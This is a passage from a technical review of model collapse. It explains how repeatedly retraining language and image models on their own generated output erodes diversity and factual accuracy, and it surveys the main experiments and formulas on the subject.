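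For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to complete sentences from the web, adding 1,000 human and 4,000 generated completions per round. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive output; human completions averaged 0.1. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over twelve rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the formula's limit because beam search doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Sharpening removes less common outputs whether they are useful or unpleasant, and beam search also reduced the share of toxic completions from 14.5% to 11.5%, while top-p left it unchanged.

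Riis argues that a later model able to represent the distribution of published text will recover it, and will pass the same distribution on if it publishes by sampling. If it always publishes the most likely wording instead, chance can decide between two wordings that are almost equally common. A wording with 51% of the corpus becomes the only one in the next corpus, but if chance had reduced its share to 49%, the other wording would have replaced it.

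### Diversity given up for quality

People accept sharpening because it improves the output. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. (MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) They describe the preference for typical outputs with a number λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means always producing the most typical output.

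Their simplest case is a bell curve. Each model estimates the curve's mean and variance from a sample, then draws new data from a curve with λ times that variance. Sampling at temperature λ has this effect, because raising a bell curve to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. The expected variance after k generations is λᵏ times the original, so with λ = 0.7, 17% remains after five generations. When λ is 1, the variance still eventually disappears through drift, but a large sample can delay that for a very long time.

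The smaller variance limits how far estimation errors can move the mean from its true value, because the mean stops drifting once the variance is gone. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar trade-off in images when they trained generators of faces and handwritten digits only on their predecessors' output. With unbiased sampling, both the quality and the variety of the images fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Biased sampling kept the digits realistic but removed nearly all the variation within each digit.

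So a developer who generates training data must choose between plain sampling, which lets through more mistakes, and sharpening, which discards more of the tail. Image experiments can't settle how this trade-off affects text, but Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared six decoding rules for language models. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. Each model then continued the first half of every passage, and its continuations replaced the human-written ones in the next round's training data. Every round started again from the original pretrained model.

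| Decoding rule | SmolLM2: diversity, first to last round | SmolLM2: final perplexity | GPT-2: diversity, first to last round | GPT-2: final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90.8 to 91.6 | 14.8 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 58.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 23.7 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 87.4 to 47.4 | 21.8 | 92.3 to 86.7 | 49.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 82.6 to 57.4 | 19.0 | 84.6 to 70.2 | 48.4 |
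| Beam search | 6.8 to 2.9 | 88.9 | 16.8 to 10.9 | 78.1 |
| Greedy | 7.0 to 3.0 | 90.2 | 1.0 to 0.7 | 82.7 |

Diversity here measures how little a passage repeats its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8. Perplexity, measured on human text, started at about 13 for SmolLM2 and 29 for GPT-2.

The results for SmolLM2 are close to what the theory predicts. Plain sampling did almost no damage in nine rounds of retraining, while sampling at a temperature of 0.9 removed about 70% of the diversity and made separate passages more similar to each other. Top-k sampling did more damage than a single truncation should, probably because a model trained on truncated text assigns some probability to unlikely tokens again, which the next truncation then removes.

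GPT-2 is the exception. It lost just as much diversity at 0.9, but plain sampling gave it the worst final perplexity of any rule that samples at random, and a diversity score well above that of human text. With plain sampling, its score on a separate measure of overall similarity to human text fell from 90 out of 100 to 7. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 spreads too much probability over implausible tokens, and plain sampling puts those tokens into its successor's training data. So whether sharpening does net harm depends partly on how good the model is. SmolLM2's results suggest that better models need sharpening less, though two small models are weak evidence.

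Keeping the older text in the corpus slows sharpening but doesn't stop it. In the example of the 10% wording, if each round added an equal batch of text generated at a temperature of 0.9, the tenth model would still use that wording 4.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% if each batch replaced the older text. The share would keep falling after that, because human text makes up a smaller part of the corpus each round. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports a test of accumulation with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on a small corpus. The model's loss on held-out text rose about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at a temperature of 1, where it barely rose.

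Even plain sampling can push outputs in one direction if a program reuses the same random numbers in every generation. In drift, each generation's random draws are independent of the last, but with reused numbers, an output favoured by chance in one generation is favoured again in the next. *Break Step* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on 2,100 of its own continuations per generation for three generations. Reusing the numbers caused a rapid loss of diversity, and giving each request its own random seed prevented it. According to *Break Step*, at least one published study of model collapse used a shared seed, so some reported speeds of collapse may partly reflect this fault.

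### The learner's own bias

Training can sharpen or flatten a distribution before decoding begins. Gilestro compared networks with ideal copying and found that the image generator sharpened the distribution, while the two sequence generators flattened it, which he calls smoothing. He could reproduce the sharpening by adding only a temperature to the standard model of drift, and the smoothing by adding only a mutation rate, which moves a little probability toward a fixed prior.

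Smoothing can counteract a low temperature, but it doesn't recover what people actually wrote. If each model in the earlier example, with the 10% wording and a temperature of 0.9, also redistributes 2% of its probability evenly between the two wordings, the minority share stops falling at about 3%. But a wording that nobody had ever used would climb to the same 3%, so the chain keeps some variety while losing the information about which wordings people used.

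Gilestro warns against judging a smoothing network by how many kinds of item it still produces, because it can keep every kind but in the wrong proportions. He instead compares the model's whole distribution with the true one. GPT-2 under plain sampling looks like a smoothing learner by this standard, because its text became more varied than human writing and resembled it much less.

In Gilestro's simulation of perfect copying, about 5% real data in each generation preserved nearly all the variety, while the image generator, which sharpens its outputs, needed about 10%. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much more real data sharpening requires.

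### Preference tuning

Most of the chatbot text that people post online comes from models that have been through a further stage, preference tuning. Developers collect judgments about which of several answers is better, turn these into a numerical reward, and train the model to score highly. To stop it from straying too far, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. If the penalty has weight w, the best possible solution is

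tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / w)

Preference tuning keeps the original ratio between two answers with equal rewards, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the range of outputs. It narrows the range when rewards differ, and even small differences matter if w is small. Suppose raters slightly prefer the 90% wording, so that its reward is higher by half of w. One round of tuning cuts the minority wording from 10% to 6.3%. If each successor learns from the tuned model's text and is then tuned the same way, the minority wording falls to 0.9% after five generations and 0.07% after ten.

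Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it sounds familiar. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the original probability, the formula raises that probability to a power, which is the same as lowering the temperature. When this familiarity bonus has the same weight as the penalty, the effective temperature is 0.5, and the 10% wording drops to 1.2% in one round. When a single model gives nearly the same answer every time, researchers call the result mode collapse. Mode collapse can happen without any loop, but in a loop the next model trains on the narrowed text.

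Preference tuning can also promote something rare, which temperature can't do. If people use a stock phrase 1% of the time and raters like it enough to give it a reward advantage of twice w, its share reaches 7% after one generation, 36% after two and 80% after three. The text still narrows, but toward the raters' taste rather than what most people wrote. Sampling the tuned model at a higher temperature makes the text more varied but doesn't restore the human proportions, because the phrase remains more common than wordings that people used more often.

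These calculations assume perfect training and raters who never change their minds, so they show the direction of change more reliably than its speed. The language-model experiments by Dohmatob, Drayson, Taori and their colleagues don't test the calculations, because none included a preference-tuning step between generations. That gap matters more as developers rely more on generated data. Gilestro cites documented pipelines for aligning leading models in which more than 98% of the data was generated.

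## How errors build up over generations

Suppose everyone who has written about a minor poet says she came from Leeds, but a language model writes that she came from York. A second model trained on this text learns the mistake, because nothing in the text contradicts it. The second model also gets some facts wrong that the first had right. A third model, trained on the second model's text, learns both sets of mistakes and adds its own.

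### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling, which makes each corpus differ by chance from the distribution of the model that generated it. This is how drift removes rare words. The second is limited expressiveness, where a model's form cannot match the distribution it has to learn, however much data it gets. The third is imperfect learning, which covers faults in the training procedure, such as a poorly chosen objective, that would remain even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

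Their example of limited expressiveness is fitting a single bell curve, or Gaussian, to data that came from two. If half of the data clusters around −3 and half around +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best single curve is centred at 0, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Values near 0 were very rare in the data, but the fitted curve makes them the most common values, about 28 times as frequent as before.

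If every model is a single bell curve, each model after the first can represent its predecessor's output exactly, so limited expressiveness alone causes errors only in the first generation. Finite samples cause new errors in every generation because each corpus is a new random draw.

Errors from imperfect learning can also recur in each generation. So can errors from shortcuts in how a model generates its output, as *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, but developers stop the process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. Even a model that had learned its data perfectly would therefore leave a trace of noise in its output. The next model learns that trace as part of the picture and adds another.

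Training each model on the previous model's output ends in pure noise if almost no fresh data is added. If fresh data makes up a fixed share of each round's training data, the damage levels off. At 20% fresh data, the final output blends material that has been blurred an average of five times, and it loses much more fine detail than coarse structure.

The three sources of error also interact. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution better, but it can also fit the random noise in its training sample better, and the next model then learns that noise.

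### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a chain of bell curves. Each model draws n numbers from its curve, and the next model takes its mean and variance from those numbers. Suresh and colleagues write one round as

new mean = old mean + a random shift with variance (old variance)/n

new variance = old variance × χ²ₙ₋₁/(n − 1)

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable, a random number whose average is n − 1, so the factor that multiplies the variance averages exactly 1. The variance still shrinks in a typical chain, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 samples per generation, it typically halves in about 68 generations, or 69 if the mean is known.

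After 690 generations, a typical chain has a thousandth of its original variance. Only about 3% of chains have more variance than they started with, but they gain so much that the average over many chains stays at its original value.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. After k generations,

expected squared shift of the mean = (k/n) × original variance

With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared shift in the mean equals the original variance by generation 100. In any one chain, the mean stops moving once the variance is gone. In about half of all chains, it settles more than 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the original mean. Larger samples delay this but barely change how far away the mean typically ends up.

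Shumailov and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both effects. The original data can have any distribution with some variance, and each model is a bell curve fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous one. As the number of generations grows, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. (The distance here is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)

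The part about distance is easy to misread. It concerns an average over chains, and rare chains with a huge variance and a far-off mean dominate that average. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a similar pair of results for the variance alone, with the mean known. The expected squared error of the variance after k generations is

[(1 + 2/n)ᵏ − 1] × (original variance)²

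which grows exponentially, yet the chance that the variance is below any given positive number approaches 1. With 100 samples and 690 generations, the expected squared error is about 860,000 times the square of the original variance. In a typical chain it is just under one times that square, because the variance has almost vanished. A developer with a single chain would probably see output with very little variety, centred on a somewhat wrong value.

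*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the information lost.

Increasing the size of the generated samples fast enough can keep the error bounded. When the variance is known, each refit of the mean adds the variance divided by that generation's sample size to the expected squared error. If the sample size doubles each generation, the total never exceeds twice the error of a model fitted to the original data. Xu and colleagues show that the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number, and faster still if the estimation method is biased, so generating the samples would quickly become expensive.

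### Label noise in regression

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, worked out the same kind of accumulation for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each model labels a new set of T₀ examples with its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ₀². The next model fits its weights to those labels and never sees the earlier ones. A final model then trains on T examples from the end of the chain, with label noise of variance σ², and its predictions are compared with the truth. If every model has more examples than inputs, the expected squared error after k generations is approximately

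σ² × φ/(1 − φ) + k × σ₀² × φ₀/(1 − φ₀), where φ = d/T and φ₀ = d/T₀

The first term is the error the final model would have if trained on clean data. The second grows in proportion to the number of generations. One of their set-ups has 300 inputs, 600 examples per generation, 1,000 examples for the final model, and noise variances of 0.04 in the chain and 0.01 at the end. Clean data would give an error of 0.0043. Each generation adds 0.04, so after ten generations the error is 0.404, about 94 times the error with clean data.

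Giving the final model more examples reduces only the first term. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the generation number, the error grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of generations, but still without limit. Eventually the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. This happens after about 25 generations if each generation has twice as many examples as inputs and the signal is 25 times as strong as the noise.

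The average squared error grows linearly with the number of generations because the noise in each generation is independent of the noise in the others, so the errors partly cancel. After ten generations, the typical error in a prediction is about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) the error from one generation. If the errors were all in the same direction, it would be ten times the error from one generation.

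Dohmatob and colleagues also describe an error that doesn't cancel and occurs even without noise. If each model has 300 inputs but only 150 examples, least squares can recover only about half of the true pattern and sets the rest to zero. Later models lose nothing more if every generation labels the same 150 examples. But if every generation gets new examples, each model loses half of what its predecessor had kept, and 97% of the pattern is gone after five generations.

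Researchers disagree on whether the regression result counts as model collapse. *Position* (2025) points out that regression under replacement qualifies if the term means error that grows without limit, but not if it means variance that shrinks toward zero.

### One false statement in the loop

Unlike a noisy number, a false sentence competes with the true version. Suppose ten sentences in a corpus give the poet's birthplace, nine correctly as Leeds and one wrongly as York. With copying alone, York's share may drift, but its expected value stays at 10%. Sharpening usually makes a false statement rarer, because it favors the more common version and most individual errors are in the minority.

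New mistakes lower the share of true sentences because there are many wrong answers and only one right one. Say each generation changes the city in 2% of the sentences about the poet, choosing at random among 49 other cities. A change always makes a true sentence false, but it corrects a false sentence only once in 49 times. If each generation's text replaces the previous generation's, the true share falls from 100% to about 82% after ten generations and 37% after fifty.

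Even at 37%, Leeds would be by far the most common answer, because the other 63% would be spread over 49 cities at an average of 1.3% each. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore still be right. But if every slip produced York, perhaps because successive models shared a bias toward it, York would overtake Leeds after about 35 generations, and the same decoding rule would then select York and eliminate the correct answer. Scattered errors are therefore much easier to recover from than shared ones, and models with similar designs and training data seem likely to share some errors.

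These figures are averages calculated from a made-up error rate. Real error rates vary from fact to fact, and a fact supported by only one or two sentences can also disappear by chance.

### Experiments on factual accuracy

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model's factual accuracy can fall while its writing remains fluent. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. In each of about 15 rounds, they replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages with the previous model's continuations and fine-tuned briefly on the resulting text. They then asked 100 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, in each of five subjects, including world religions, geography and US history.

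At first the models answered well. Then they entered a phase the paper calls "confidently wrong", in which their answers were well formed but increasingly false. This phase began late in the run with 25% generated text, around the middle with 50%, and within a few generations with 100%. With 100%, the models later produced gibberish, and their accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing.

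One question was why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the 25% run, the original model gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. By the sixth generation, the model answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 93.6%, which rose to 98.2% by the tenth. All three runs should start from the same unmodified model, but in the printed example that model answers correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third.

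The experiment is weaker evidence about the spread of false facts than the paper's title suggests. It has no run with 0% generated text, so some of the decline could come from repeated fine-tuning on short Wikipedia passages. It also doesn't trace any particular false statement from one model's text into the next model. The models may simply have lost knowledge from their original training.

Two further results fit that reading. When the team used passages about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by only 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general passages. In one test on US history, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but not until the eighth when it asked for a short answer. A model that had lost a fact altogether should get it wrong in either format, so part of the decline was probably in the model's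 ability to follow the prompt.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) comes closer to following individual facts. Le invented 2,000 people with made-up names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of them hundreds of times, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. In some runs, a set share of the people moved to a new city between generations. The fresh text always gave the current city, so an outdated answer was a false statement with a known origin.

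Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations. In each generation, 10% to 50% of the training text was fresh, and the previous model generated the rest. Some runs restarted from the original pretrained model every generation, while others continued from the previous generation's weights. These are the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10.

| People who move per generation | All text fresh: correct | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated |
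|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 53% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 52% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 53% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

When nobody moved, the restarted chains stored roughly a third as many facts as a chain with only fresh text. The continued chains stored more than either, because each model added facts from its training text to those it had already learned. This was a drawback when people moved, because the models also kept their old addresses.

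Some of the outdated answers must be random guesses that happened to name an earlier city. At the 40% rate, each person had lived in about three earlier cities by the generations that Le measured, so a random wrong answer would name one of them about 6% of the time. Such guesses could account for most of the 8% in the restarted chains, but they can't explain the 21% in the continued ones.

Le describes the restarted chains with a simple formula. Let φ be the chance that fresh text alone teaches the model a fact, s the chance that copying passes on a fact the previous model knew, and u the chance that the fact has changed. Then

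share known next = φ + (1 − φ) × s × (1 − u) × share known now

If φ is 0.3 and s is 0.8, the share known settles at 68% if no facts change. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 60%, and about 8% of answers are also outdated. Le measured φ and s in the unchanging world, then used them to predict results in the changing one. For people mentioned once or a few times, the predictions for accuracy and outdated answers were off by less than three percentage points on average. The formula failed for the most frequently mentioned people and described the continued chains poorly.

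Le's outdated facts all began as true statements in human text, so they were initially as common as any other fact about the same person. An invented fact usually starts as a single error, and the experiment doesn't show how often such an error becomes established in later generations.

A single round of contamination may do no measurable harm. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy, though their test was small and covered only one generation.

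### Whether errors must compound

The claim that errors compound rests on three premises: nothing corrects them, they don't cancel, and developers discard the old data. A general formula shows how much depends on the first. Suppose each generation adds a new error of size e in the same direction, and passes on a multiple a of the error it inherited:

next error = a × current error + e

| Share of inherited error passed on (a) | Error after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
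|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1e | 4.5e | 5e |
| 1 | 1e | 10e | 50e |
| 1.1 | 1e | 15.9e | 1,164e |

If each model multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds new error e, the total error grows steadily when a is 1. Any regular correction makes a less than 1, and the total then levels off at e/(1 − a). With 20% fresh human text, a is 0.8 and the limit is 5e, which matches the limit Taori and Hashimoto derived for bias. If each model amplifies the errors it inherits, a is above 1 and the total grows exponentially. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves exponential growth under its own assumptions when there is too little real data. People use both "accumulate" and "compound" for all three cases, so the assumptions matter more than the choice of word.

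Correction can come from fresh text, from people who check answers, or from a pretrained model that developers return to in each round, but none of these is guaranteed. New human text corrects a model's errors only if its writers found things out for themselves. Le models a population in which each person either looks up a fact at a cost or asks the latest language model for free, then writes down the answer for the next model to learn. People switch to whichever option has the higher net benefit, so the language model's accuracy settles at 1 − c, where c is the cost of looking something up as a share of the value of a right answer. If c is 0.3, the language model ends up 70% accurate. This shows how text written by people can carry a model's mistakes back into training, though Le assumes that everyone has the same costs and hasn't tested the result on real users.

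Errors build up when every generation adds them in the same direction, as with the blurring in diffusion models and the weights that shrink toward zero. Random noise partly cancels, as it does in the regression formula.

Accumulation makes the third premise false and keeps the regression error bounded, but the error can still be substantial. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and generated data generally leaves an extra error unless the generated share shrinks toward zero. This differs from the collapse in Shumailov's theorem because the extra error needn't grow from one generation to the next.

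A single chain of models is a simplification, because a developer may train on text from several models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of linear regression models that learn from one another. If the models are of comparable quality, whether one collapses depends only on its position in the network. According to the paper, a much worse model would probably worsen any model that trains on its output, whatever the network's structure.

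### Errors within a single answer

People also use the term "compounding errors" for a mistake that a model makes early in a long answer and then builds on. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one wrong step in a calculation can spoil every later step. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never corrected a mistake, a 100-step answer would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

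No training happens in between, so the model's parameters stay the same. If the user deletes the answer and asks again, the new attempt starts without the mistake. A model can also notice and fix an error while answering, which makes the 37% figure pessimistic. In the training loop, by contrast, the mistake affects the next model's parameters and can reappear in answers to many users. A mistake in a single answer enters the loop when someone publishes the text and a developer trains on it.

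## Experiments that retrained language models on their own text

In the best-known experiment on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and gave the model each block as a prompt. The model wrote the next 64 tokens by beam search, keeping five candidate passages at a time. The next generation trained on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. The team continued this process for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

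The researchers tested each generation on human text from wikitext2. Fine-tuning on human text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. For the runs that kept no human text, they describe the later loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means a rise of 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. It can't mean a change from 20 to 28, because the starting value was 34. The accompanying chart, whose scale runs from 35 to 60, roughly fits the first reading. Even the worst of these models therefore predicted the test text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

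In a second set of runs, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original human text. The chart for these runs has a scale of only 32 to 42, and Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of performance minor. However, the human text was not the only difference between the two sets, because the models in the second set made ten passes over their data instead of five.

One prompt came from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with Revival architecture and dated the same church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The next generation wrote about St Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced a list of two dozen languages. The ninth described a place with some of the world's largest populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

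The team used the first model to compute the perplexity of every passage that later generations wrote. This revealed the two changes described earlier, a growing cluster of very predictable passages and a new tail of passages that the first model would hardly ever have produced. We would expect sharpening to produce the cluster. The new tail comes from errors and doesn't bring back the rare human material the models had lost. The jackrabbit example shows a bit of both, because after two kinds of "-tailed jackrabbits" a third is very predictable, but blue and yellow ones don't exist.

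Much of the generated text consisted of repeated phrases, but small models often repeat themselves even when they aren't trained on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that the model has already used. Perplexity doubled because the penalty pushed each model toward less likely continuations, which its successor then learned from. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. But the penalty also distorts the text, so this test can't show what retraining on undistorted text would do.

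### What the OPT-125m design can show

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but their language-model experiment involves very little of it. Beam search isn't random, so chance enters almost entirely through training. Beam search also strongly sharpens the model's distribution toward likely text in every generation. Drayson and colleagues found that the extent of collapse depends on the decoding rule, so some of the damage to OPT-125m may come from beam search.

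Two other choices probably slowed the models' drift away from the human text. Every prompt in every generation came from the human articles, which kept steering the models back to the original topics. Each generation also started from a pretrained model rather than from the previous generation's weights.

The model was small even by 2023 standards. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat the experiment with larger models trained from scratch. They chose not to because training one moderately large model emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime.

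### Variety of words, grammar and meaning

Perplexity measures variety only indirectly. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured it directly in six generations of OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family. They used three writing tasks: news summaries, scientific abstracts and short stories. Each model after the first started as a fresh copy of OPT-350M and trained only on its predecessor's text.

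Their lexical measures include the share of a text's three-word sequences that are distinct. For syntax, they turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical links between words and measured how much the trees differed on average. For meaning, they used a neural network to place each sentence in a space where similar sentences lie close together, then took the average distance between sentences. Each cell below gives the scores for human text, the first model's text and the sixth model's text.

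| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

The first model trained only on human text, so the drop from human text to its output happened before any model trained on generated text. For stories, that first drop accounts for 26 of the 32 points lost in distinct three-word sequences, and the next five generations account for the other six or so.

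Guo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that variety falls fastest in the most creative task, story writing. From the first model to the sixth, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. The results for sentence structure fit the conclusion better. Its variety fell by 54% for stories and almost as much for news summaries, but rose slightly for abstracts.

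The decoding settings also differed between tasks. Stories used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, abstracts used 0.5 for both, and news summaries used a top-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3. A top-p of 0.1 nearly always leaves only the most likely token, so the news summaries came close to greedy decoding. The stories had the loosest settings and lost the smallest share of their three-word sequences once the loop began. Guo and colleagues argue that decoding isn't the deciding factor, but all three settings favor likely tokens, and the design can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the settings.

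The abstracts clearly show overproduction of a common feature, the link to code or data that often ends a computational linguistics abstract. By the third generation, one sample abstract contained several links in a row, and by the fifth it was mostly links and announcements of released code. The web addresses also look invented, so the example shows both sharpening and error.

Variety of meaning hardly changed, but it was measured by the distance between sentences, which can't distinguish a text with many ideas from one whose sentences are unrelated. Guo and colleagues found that sentences in the later texts fitted together less well, so the stable score may not mean that the texts kept their range of ideas.

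### Correct expressions and a single survivor

Natural language is hard to score automatically for correctness. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, avoided this problem by using logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 different expressions that all evaluate to True. They then generated 10,000 expressions from it at a temperature of 0.8 and trained a new model from scratch on that output. They repeated this process for 50 generations.

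Under replacement, about a fifth of the first model's expressions were wrong, almost all because they evaluated to False. By the sixth generation, every expression evaluated to True. Meanwhile, the expressions became more alike, measured by how many tokens would have to change to turn one into another. By generation 39, the model wrote the same expression every time.

The number of distinct expressions stayed stable for about ten generations, even though the expressions were already growing more similar. It then fell to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21. A developer who counted only exact duplicates would not have noticed the loss of variety until much of it had already happened.

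In a second set of runs, Briesch and colleagues started from expressions that were all False. The first model wrote some True ones, and later generations eliminated them. In both sets of runs, the loop removed whichever kind was in the minority, so the earlier rise in correctness is unlikely to mean that the models were getting better at logic. The loop improves correctness only if most of the text is correct to begin with, and sharpening removes a scattered factual error under the same condition.

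Five more chains started from an equal mix of True and False. After ten generations, one had moved quickly to True, one quickly to False and one slowly toward True, while two remained balanced. The direction was evidently random, but drift alone can't explain the speed, because with 10,000 expressions per generation it would typically move a 50% share by only about 1.6 percentage points in ten generations. Something must have amplified the small early imbalances, most likely the low temperature combined with imperfect fitting.

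The main results come from one run per setting, and a language with only eight tokens has no real equivalent of a rare fact or an unusual phrase. Still, the experiment is one of the few that follow a language model to late collapse.

### Training from scratch with plain sampling

OPT-125m had already been trained before its loop began, and it received human prompts throughout. In *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) removed both the earlier training and the human prompts. They used TinyStories, a collection of about two million simple children's stories, and trained models with 1 million and 33 million parameters. Each generation started from random weights and learned only from its predecessor's text, a million sequences of 600 tokens. The models wrote from an empty prompt by plain sampling, so the decoding method did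 not further favor likely tokens. The experiment ran for 40 generations.

Perplexity on human stories rose throughout, and faster for the smaller model. The text's entropy, which is higher when tokens are spread more evenly over the vocabulary, increased until generation 25 and then dropped sharply. The number of non-words kept growing even after that.

In the printed samples, the first generation produced ordinary sentences about a little boy called Sam. A doubled word appears in generation 11 ("Ellie Ellie was feeling excited") and another in generation 16. One sample from generation 26 consists entirely of the word "bar", and one from generation 36 entirely of "frog".

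A build-up of errors fits this narrowing better than genetic drift, to which Wang and colleagues compare it. Drift seems far too slow, because with 600 million tokens per generation, ideal copying would leave the overall mix of words almost unchanged after 40 generations. If errors build up instead, odd words and combinations would first make the text more varied. Then, once a model writes a word twice in a row by mistake, its successor learns that the word can follow itself, and later models write longer runs of it.

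The team also tested whether the models were still a useful starting point for other work. They fine-tuned each generation on human examples of eight classification tasks and compared it with a model of the same size that had random weights. Early generations beat this baseline at judging the sentiment of reviews, spotting paraphrased questions and matching questions to answers. Accuracy declined in later generations, which did worse than the random-weights model on some tasks.

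Not all of the tests were informative. Every generation scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The team also asked GPT-3.5 to grade story completions for grammar and consistency, and the grades fell over the generations. But GPT-3.5 also gave surprisingly high grades to about half of the random strings from an untrained model, so its grades are weak evidence.

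Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that every model of this kind must collapse. They write each generation's errors as extra counts added to the original word counts, and argue that if the extra counts grow without limit, the original ones stop mattering. The proof is weaker evidence of collapse than the experiment, because the extra counts can themselves depend on the original text. If successive models alternated between giving a word a probability of 50% and 51%, the extra counts would grow forever, yet the output would never stray more than a percentage point from the human text.

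### Newer models

The early experiments used models that were weak even when the papers came out. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a much more capable small model from Alibaba. They had it answer 3,000 trivia questions in up to 32 tokens each, then trained it on its own answers. They did this for five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights, and ran the standard version of the experiment with three random seeds.

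Accuracy on 600 separate exam questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became much more confident in its next-token choices. Their average entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117, which is like going from 1.34 equally likely options per token to 1.12. Accuracy on the fifth of the exam questions it answered most confidently fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Sumit and colleagues then looked for the cause. If a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the average push on its parameters is zero:

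Σ p(y) × ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here y runs over all possible answers, p(y) is the probability the model gives to each, and ∇ ln p(y) is the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely. Each training example makes one answer more likely and the others less likely. When answers occur exactly as often as the model predicts, these changes cancel on average. This matches the result for drift that an item's expected share stays the same.

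The standard loop departed from this ideal by using top-p sampling at 0.95 and training on each answer twice. Changing these settings one at a time, and then together, gave the following results.

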